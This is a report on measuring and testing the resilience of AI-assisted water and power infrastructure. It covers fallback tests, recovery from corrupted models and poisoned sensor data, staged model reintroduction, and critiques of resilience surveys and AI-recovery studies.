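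The real attacks that inspired the scenarios also ended differently from the simulations. The simulated grid collapsed within 15 seconds in two of the three scenarios, while CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid could have lost all 30 sites and stayed stable.

The difference in scale may explain much of this. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5 per cent of Poland's total. The simulated attacks removed 10.5 and 14.1 per cent, two to three times that share. They show what might happen to a grid after losses that large, but they are not evidence of how close Poland came to a blackout.

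Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, suggested that the danger was greater. Asked whether the country had come close to a blackout, he said it had been "very close", according to Notes from Poland. CERT Polska's conclusion seems better supported because it is based on an analysis of the capacity at risk rather than an answer in an interview.

### A ten-step method

A utility can also measure resilience without combining everything in one index. Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures*, set out a method for choosing and using a small set of indicators, with particular attention to infrastructure that uses AI. The publisher drew new attention to it in July 2026 with KeAi's *New framework to model critical infrastructure resilience* (2026). Its ten steps are roughly as follows:

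1. Decide why the organisation needs to measure resilience.
2. Choose between quantitative and qualitative indicators.
3. Check which data exist from before, during and after a disruption.
4. Specify the operating conditions, such as steady running or a particular season.
5. Choose the scale, from one component to several connected systems.
6. Decide which stage of the disruption to measure.
7. Select the indicators.
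8. Collect the data and calculate the results.
9. Keep monitoring.
10. Make improvements and measure again.

This procedure is more useful to an assessor than the multidimensional index in one respect, because it keeps the results separate and someone can check each of them. The order of the steps is also sensible, because a utility that checks its data in step 3 will not promise a measure in step 7 that it cannot calculate.

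The choice of indicators is less convincing. Twelve experts helped to rank five of them, and the probability of a disruption came first, followed by energy self-sufficiency, loss of functionality (the same integral as *L*), recovery time and the lowest level of performance. The criteria included cost, manageability and ease of computation, so the ranking partly reflects convenience. A utility should not ignore the lowest level of performance despite its rank, because it may be the most important indicator for a hospital that needs a minimum water pressure.

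Aghazadeh Ardebili and colleagues tried the method on public data from a water pump that failed in the summer of 2018. They reported a recovery time of 175.5 hours, but the start and end times they give for it are 166.5 hours apart. The times they give for the loss of functionality are 175.5 hours apart. The maintenance data list about 140 hours for what seems to be the same failure, because that figure covers only the time until the end of the repair. Even for one pump, the recovery time depends on which events are used as its start and end.

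The pump scored zero for energy self-sufficiency because the data included no backup power source. An assessor should record this as "unknown", since there may have been an unlisted generator. It is also unclear from the data whether there was a spare pump. If there was, customers may have lost no water during the week when the pump's performance curve was at or near zero.

Aghazadeh Ardebili and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for an acceptable loss of functionality and largely neglects social effects. Longo and colleagues call for standardised measures that include probabilities. Until such standards exist, a utility has to set its own limits, preferably before it sees the results.

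### What to measure when the system uses AI

All five indicators in the ten-step method would apply equally well to a pump without AI. A utility that relies on learned models needs at least four more.

The most basic measure is the service the infrastructure can deliver with the AI off, which varies from day to day. At the waterworks, the fixed 3 and 5 metre levels are enough on an average day. On a hot morning, however, the town might use 260 cubic metres an hour for six hours while the pump supplies 200. A learned scheduler would have filled the tank to 5 metres overnight, enough to cover the shortfall. Under the fixed rule, the level might be only 3 metres when the peak begins. The tank would then lose 60 cubic metres an hour and run dry after five hours, and in the sixth the town would get only 77 per cent of the water it needs. The utility should report both results, 100 per cent on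 an average day and 77 per cent in the worst hour of a hot one.

The next measure is the time taken to notice a corrupted model. The clock should start when the model's first harmful output reaches the equipment or staff, and stop when people no longer rely on the model. If an alarm sounds at two in the morning but nobody acts on it until seven, those five hours count. The time when staff understand the cause is worth recording separately. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant got the cause wrong at first.

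The time to restore a trusted model runs from when staff stop using the old one until a replacement has passed its tests on data that the utility has good reason to trust. Restoring a backup that may be poisoned does not end this period.

These three measures determine much of the loss. If *q*m is the service while the corrupted model is in use, *q*f the service under the fallback, *T*n the time to notice and *T*r the time to restore, then

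*L* ≈ (1 − *q*m)*T*n + (1 − *q*f)*T*r.

Suppose a corrupted model cuts service to 90 per cent for 12 hours before staff notice. They then run the fallback at 99 per cent for 30 days while they rebuild the model. The utility loses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 service-hours under the corrupted model and 0.01 × 720 = 7.2 under the fallback. A better detector could prevent at most 1.2 service-hours of loss, while improving the fallback from 99 to 99.8 per cent would prevent almost 5.8. If the fallback delivered full service, the utility could take as long as it needed to rebuild the model without losing more service, though the delay would still cost money.

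The fourth measure is the share of service that depends on one shared model. Suppose six of a region's ten waterworks use the same forecaster, and those six serve 70 per cent of the region's customers. If a faulty update cuts their service by a fifth, the region loses 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent of its service. Counting waterworks instead of customers would give 12 per cent. The dependency graph shows which models with different names should be counted as one.

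Of the four measures, only this share describes how the system is built, so the utility can calculate it without a real or simulated disruption. *Resilience assessment and planning in power distribution systems* (2023) calls measures of a system's features attribute-based and measures of what it delivers performance-based, and recommends using both.

A restored model may also have new weaknesses. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) studied an industrial robot that learned to sort objects from human demonstrations and kept learning as it worked. After repeated disruptions, including darkness that changed what its camera recorded, the robot showed "catastrophic forgetting", meaning that new learning had damaged what it learned earlier. A waterworks is very different from a sorting robot, but a forecasting model that engineers retrain after a flood could similarly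 become worse at predicting a drought. Tests of a restored model should therefore include the conditions it handled well before the event.

Rimawi's measure of steadiness would also suit a utility. It tracks how often performance moves between acceptable and unacceptable levels, which matters because a system that keeps failing and recovering is hard to rely on even if its average performance is good. His definition of performance would fit less well because it depends on how much the robot does without human help. If staff at a waterworks switch off a suspect model and run the pump by hand, the performance curve should stay at 100 per cent as long as the town has its water.

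### Comparing two designs with ranges

Most of these numbers are estimates. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* notes that very few studies have examined the curves of real outages, and that researchers usually rely on simulated ones. A single value for each design can therefore make the estimates seem more precise than they are.

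Suppose the utility whose service fell to 60 per cent is choosing between an AI-assisted recovery and a manual one. If service stays at 60 per cent for *h* hours and then returns to full at a steady rate over *r* hours, the loss is 0.4*h* + 0.2*r*. The table gives a best guess for each input, with the plausible range in brackets.

| Design | Hours at 60% | Hours to recover | Loss, best guess | Loss, range |
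|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 2 (1–3) | 4 (3–12) | 1.6 | 1.0–3.6 |
| Manual | 2.5 (2–3) | 6 (5–7) | 2.2 | 1.8–2.6 |

The AI-assisted design does better when only the best guesses are compared. The ranges show that it could also do much worse, mainly because nobody knows how long recovery would take if operators stopped trusting the tool.

The utility can then work out how likely distrust would have to be to change the decision. Let *p* be the probability that operators distrust the tool during an event, which raises the loss from 1.6 to 2.8. The average loss is 1.6 + 1.2*p*, which equals the manual design's 2.2 when *p* is 0.5. The AI-assisted design therefore has the lower average loss if operators would distrust the tool in fewer than half of such events. An exercise with the control-room staff could probably show whether *p* is above or below 0.5, even if it couldn't measure *p*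 exactly. But if the utility can't accept any loss above 3, it should choose the manual design whatever *p* is.

One design can be better in every case even when the two designs' ranges of loss overlap. Suppose a crew takes between 1 and 5 hours to reach the site, depending on the roads, and service stays at 60 per cent until it arrives. One design then needs 4 hours to recover and the other needs 3. The slower design's loss ranges from 1.2 to 2.8 and the faster design's from 1.0 to 2.6, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Yet the faster design's loss is 0.2 lower in every case, because the roads delay the crew equally under both designs. The assessor should therefore test both designs against the same set of events and report the range of the difference in loss.

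Simulated results are uncertain too, because the number of runs is limited. The central controller failed badly in 5 storms out of 100, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent. Its average loss could therefore be from about 0.9 to 2.6 service-hours, so its apparent advantage over the local controllers' 1.6 may not be real. Even with 50 bad storms out of 1,000, the range would be about 1.2 to 1.8, which still includes 1.6. More simulations would narrow the range further, but the utility doesn't need them if it has already decided it can't accept a loss of 20 service-hours.

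## Checking that the service can run and recover without its AI

The waterworks' demand forecaster has a fallback, fixed pump levels of 3 and 5 metres, but nobody has tried it for 14 months. Any estimate of what the town would lose after an attack depends on whether the fallback works. The assessor can test this by switching the forecaster off on a quiet day and timing what follows.

CISA and its partner agencies expect every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to decide beforehand how far a model's performance or safety can fall before a non-AI system takes over. They leave operators to design the test of whether the service can run and recover without its AI.

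### A fallback test

At the waterworks, the test could have six steps:

1. Choose the component. Models that act without approval come first, starting with the one whose fallback has gone untried the longest.
2. Write down the trigger for switching it off. "The forecast differs from the same day last week by more than 15 per cent" is usable, while "the forecast looks wrong" is not. Each shift also needs a named person who can give the order without asking anyone.
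3. Set limits for the test. The float switch stays connected, and a technician already at the tank restores automatic control if the level falls to 3 metres during manual operation.
4. Block the model's output. If staff merely ignore the model, a schedule already on its way to the PLC could overwrite the fixed levels an hour later.
5. Hand control to the PLC's fixed levels, and later to a person.
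6. Time every step, including the return to normal.

The table gives an invented result.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A wrong forecast appears on the operator's screen, but the assessor has blocked it from reaching the PLC |
| 09:25 | The operator notices |
| 09:40 | The supervisor orders the forecaster off |
| 09:45 | The PLC is using the fixed levels |
| 10:00 | The assessor switches the PLC to manual, with the tank at 5 metres and the pump off |
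| 10:35 | A second technician, sent from the depot, reaches the tank |
| 10:50 | The pump is running by hand |

The equipment change took 5 minutes, while noticing the problem and deciding what to do took 40. If the supervisor spent 15 minutes trying to phone the supplier, a clearer trigger for making the change would help more than faster software.

In the mild-day test, the manual handover took 50 minutes. The tank's level fell by a metre, leaving more than three hours' supply. On a hot morning, with the tank at 3 metres and the town using 260 cubic metres an hour, the water would last only 69 minutes, so the same handover would leave 19 minutes to spare. An assessor should therefore recalculate the results of a mild-day test for the worst day of the year.

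### What the fallback must not share

The fixed levels still need the level sensor, but a simple timer would not. If it ran the pump for 40 minutes in every hour, the tank would receive about 133 cubic metres an hour, slightly more than the town's average use. Over a ten-hour road closure, the level would rise by about 1.3 metres, and the float switch would prevent an overflow. The timer could not meet demand on a hot morning, but it would keep the town supplied during an ice storm even if the level reading were falsified.

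The assessment should examine the network just as closely, because an operator who starts the pump "manually" from the control room still depends on the link to the tank. Relying on one supplier can also create a shared weakness, because a "basic mode" sold with an AI product may run on the same computer and receive the same updates as the AI.

Repairs can depend on systems that the attack has disabled. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to look for recovery procedures that need a licensing server or a business network. For example, operators can't use a saved copy of the PLC's program if the software that loads it must first contact the software's maker and the attack has cut that connection.

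An AI supplier might also go out of business. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who runs the security company Dragos, asks whether operators could run manually or with older systems if an AI product suddenly became unavailable. To find weaknesses that the AI and its fallback share, the assessor can disconnect the cloud, the historian and the control-room network one at a time during the test and see whether the fallback keeps working.

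### Skills, staff and alarms

A technician may hold the right certificate but not have started the pump by hand for three years. CISA observes that involving people in decisions helps them keep the skills they need in an emergency. It also suggests training them to check a model's output in other ways, such as by measuring vibration, temperature or voltage, or by using their own senses. At the waterworks, each technician could run the pump by hand once a quarter and read the gauge while there.

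The number of staff can limit manual operation more than their skill does. Suppose a utility has four remote pumping sites that each need one person around the clock when run manually. Covering all four for 48 hours takes sixteen 12-hour shifts. Six qualified technicians working one shift a day can cover only 12, enough for three sites. Over longer periods, they would also need days off. Staffing one site for a full week takes 168 hours, more than four people's normal working time.

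Switching off a model can also increase the number of alarms that operators receive. Suppose a model normally combines 600 raw alarms a day into 30 messages. Without it, the operator gets 25 alarms an hour. If each takes three minutes, handling one hour's alarms would take 75 minutes. The test should count the alarms with the model off, and the utility should have a short list of those staff must answer first. A working model can also cause overload, and CISA warns that mistaken AI alarms can distract operators and lead to needless shutdowns.

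### Where the 15 per cent figure comes from

Writers on infrastructure security often quote the figure that only 15 per cent of organisations can run manually for more than two days. It comes from a 2026 survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the question, which asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control from a SCADA or similar system.

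| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
| Remainder, presumably not capable | 11% |

The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that an industry coalition repeated the figure a week later. Most of the 85 per cent who did not report full capability answered "partially" or "don't know", so the figure alone does not show that they would all fail. Among those who gave a definite answer, a quarter said they were fully capable.

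The answers are opinions rather than test results, and the question did not mention AI. Hinton (2026) adds in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven companies sponsored the survey and that several of them sell industrial monitoring tools. An earlier survey by the SANS Institute found that 56 per cent had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. Having a plan is much easier than running safely for two days, so the difference between the surveys doesn't mean that capability has since collapsed.

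SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and all who answered expected production to continue. But SANS asked them about a complete failure of office IT, which a plant can often survive on its own control systems, and did not publish how many replied. The "don't know" answers are more worrying than the gap between the two surveys, because a utility can find the answer by running a test. Only 29 per cent of the practitioners' organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year.

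Two days may also be too short. Hinton reports that 31 per cent of ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for 8 to 30 days, and another 11 per cent for one to three months.

### Planning for three months

Governments have begun to plan for such long disruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) advises operators to be able to maintain critical services for three months with vital OT cut off from the internet and all other networks. CISA's programme of the same name calls for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

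A forecaster that runs in a supplier's cloud would be unavailable throughout that time, so its fallback has to work for a whole season. At the waterworks, a second pair of fixed levels for hot weather, 4.5 and 5.2 metres, would prevent the shortage on hot mornings. During the six-hour peak, the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour more than the pump supplies, which lowers the water level in the tank by 3.6 metres. If the tank started at 4.5 metres, it would still hold 0.9 metres at the end. The change would cost little beyond some extra electricity at expensive hours.

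Isolation is harder at older plants. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some legacy systems cannot be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. *CI Fortify* (2026), later advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, partly addresses this objection by including network controls for sites where physical separation isn't achievable. Those controls are weaker than physical separation, but a plant that can't disconnect can still find out which services fail when it tries.

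### Recovering from a corrupted model

Staff who suspect that someone has corrupted a model should switch to the fallback and keep using it while they investigate. CISA advises operators to include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system in their safety procedures and incident plans, but it doesn't give steps for restoring a model.

To preserve evidence, staff copy the model, its settings, its recent inputs and outputs, and the controllers' logs to storage that the intruder can't reach. They do this before resetting anything, unless waiting would endanger people. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the resets erased the logs. Staff also need to know that the intruder has gone, or the intruder may compromise the new model too.

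They then look for the last trustworthy data and model. The backups may all be too recent to help. For example, an attacker might shift the recorded tank level by 5 centimetres a month and go undetected for 30 months, by which time the error is 1.5 metres. If the utility keeps 12 monthly backups, the oldest dates from month 18, when the error was already 90 centimetres, so every backup contains false levels even though it would pass a file-integrity check.

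Retraining alone doesn't solve the problem. If the utility trains a new model on the last three years of readings, 30 of the 36 months of data will be false. To find the six clean months, staff need a record that the attacker couldn't change, such as the gauge readings in a technician's paper logbook. The usable data ends on the date when the historian's readings start to differ from the logbook's. A utility should therefore keep some backups offline, and keep them for longer than a slow attack could go unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends offline, tested backups of firmware, configuration and processes, and it makes sense to back up models and their training data in the same way.

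The utility can now roll back to an old model or retrain on the clean data. An old model is quicker to restore but may not reflect two years of changes in the town, while six months of data for training a new one may not include a summer. If neither model beats the simple rule, "the same as this day last week", the utility should stay on the fallback and collect more data.

A model that passes this comparison can return in stages.

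| Stage | What the forecaster may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Produce schedules that nobody uses | 30 days without a serious error, plus a good result on data from the hottest week |
| Recommending | Suggest levels, which an operator checks and enters | 30 more days without an unsafe suggestion |
| Limited control | Set levels between 3 and 5 metres | A full season, including one more fallback test |
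| Normal control | Use the PLC's normal limits | None, but any trigger returns it to recording |

Thirty days without a serious error are only modest evidence, because by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as one day in ten. This uncertainty is a good reason to have the later stages, and a fallback good enough that nobody feels pressure to hurry.

*Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), by PCAST, a panel that advised the US president, proposes measuring both the time needed to restore a system from a backup and the time needed to rebuild it from scratch. For a trained model, the rebuild time should include the time needed to find clean data, which may be longer than the training time.

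### Exercises with several failures at once

PCAST recommends testing for at least 24 hours without the internet, and for at least 24 hours under manual control without SCADA. It also recommends testing against combined physical and cyber attacks that strike several points at once.

The waterworks can build such an exercise around the ice storm. At 07:00, the exercise leader announces that ice has closed the hill road for ten hours. At 08:00, saboteurs damage the radio mast, which cuts off the tank and the crew's phones. The control-room screen keeps showing the last reading, 4.2 metres. Unknown to staff, an intruder has also frozen the reading sent to the PLC at 4.2 metres, so the pump will never start. At average use, the tank will be empty by 11:30.

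Staff may trust the screen for the first hour. Once they stop, they won't be able to reach the tank or send it a command, so the 40-minute timer has to start without them. The utility could program the PLC to start the timer whenever the level reading stays exactly the same for 30 minutes. An attacker could get around this by moving the reading up and down convincingly, so the utility could also station a technician at the tank before a forecast storm.

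The SANS Institute recommends a quarterly discussion exercise led by engineers. Plant managers and front-line operators should attend because they would run the plant by hand, but in the survey of executives only 58 per cent required them to, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security staff. After the discussion exercise, the utility can test parts of the plan in practice, for example by disconnecting the radio link for an hour while a technician stands beside the pump.

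### What a digital twin can prove

A digital twin lets the utility run this exercise hundreds of times, with different water levels and delays, without emptying a real tank. It can show that a plan is physically impossible, for example if the tank empties in three and a half hours and the crew needs four.

A digital twin is much weaker evidence that a plan will work. Its designers probably left out problems such as a frozen padlock, a flat radio battery or a supervisor who doesn't believe the alarm. CISA says that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling, but tests of manual pumping usually need to model them.

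The utility can check the twin against each live test. If the twin predicts a level of 4 metres after the 50-minute handover and the gauge shows 3.8, about 20 cubic metres of water are unaccounted for. The cause might be a leak, a faulty meter or higher demand than the twin assumed, and staff should find out which before they rely on the twin again.

### Whether AI makes recovery faster

An AI system can monitor thousands of readings at once and start a repair without waiting for staff to meet. This could be decisive against an attack that spreads in seconds. The evidence that AI greatly shortens repair time is weaker.

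*Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) reports that their AI-driven system repaired a network in 8 minutes, compared with 45 for a conventional system. The researchers simulated 5G and 6G communication networks, not a power or water plant. Several AI controllers vote on each change to the network, fixed rules block unsafe changes, and the system automatically restores earlier settings if service deteriorates.

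| | AI-driven | Conventional | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 seconds | 15 minutes | The 3 seconds is reported as a result; the conventional system "might take up to" 15 minutes while people read logs |
| Repair | 8 minutes | 45 minutes | The 8 minutes is reported as a result, without a range; the 45 is for manual recovery, with no explanation of how anyone timed it |

Network simulators don't include repair crews, so the 45 minutes was almost certainly an assumption. The claim that repair is 5.6 times faster therefore compares a reported simulation result with an unexplained figure. Lizos and colleagues also report that automatic rollback kept interruptions below 50 milliseconds, but they don't explain how this fits with an 8-minute repair.

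Part of the gain may come from the fixed safety rules and automatic rollback rather than from AI. A conventional network could also have both, so a fair comparison would include one that did. The rollback restores the settings in use just before the last approved change, so if the controllers approve two bad changes in a row, it restores the settings from the first.

Evidence from real incidents is also hard to interpret. Lee cites Dragos data in which organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in 5 days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be better prepared in other ways. The monitoring also need not involve AI. Fast detection doesn't guarantee fast repair. The SANS Institute (2025) found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours, but took more than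 a month to fully remediate almost one in five.

The benefit of speed depends on the process. Detecting a stopped pump in 3 seconds instead of 15 minutes saves the waterworks about 30 centimetres of water, which the town would rarely notice. The 2025 cascade in Spain cut the peninsula off from France in less than half a minute. Detecting a failure 15 minutes sooner could matter greatly there, but an 8-minute repair would come too late.

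Faster recovery can also make people more dependent on the tool that provides it. PCAST warns that when operators reinforce a component after a failure, people trust it more and build more dependencies on it. Suppose the 8 and 45 minutes are correct, but a team that has relied on the AI for years now needs 180 minutes to recover by hand. If the AI is unavailable in a fraction *q* of incidents, the average recovery time in minutes is

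8(1 − *q*) + 180*q* = 8 + 172*q*.

This exceeds 45 minutes when *q* is above about 0.22, so the AI slows average recovery if it fails in more than about one incident in five. If the team stays in practice and can still recover the service by hand in 45 minutes, the average is 8 + 37*q* minutes, which is never more than 45.

Even if the AI rarely fails by accident, an attacker may be able to make it unavailable during the most serious incident. The practised team would then need 45 minutes and the unpractised team three hours. The same problem affects designs such as RESILAGENT, in which people must approve any high-impact action, because approval gives little protection if the approver has forgotten how to do the job. A utility that adopts an AI recovery tool should therefore keep running some of its drills without the tool, and count the staff time for those drills as part of the tool's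 cost.
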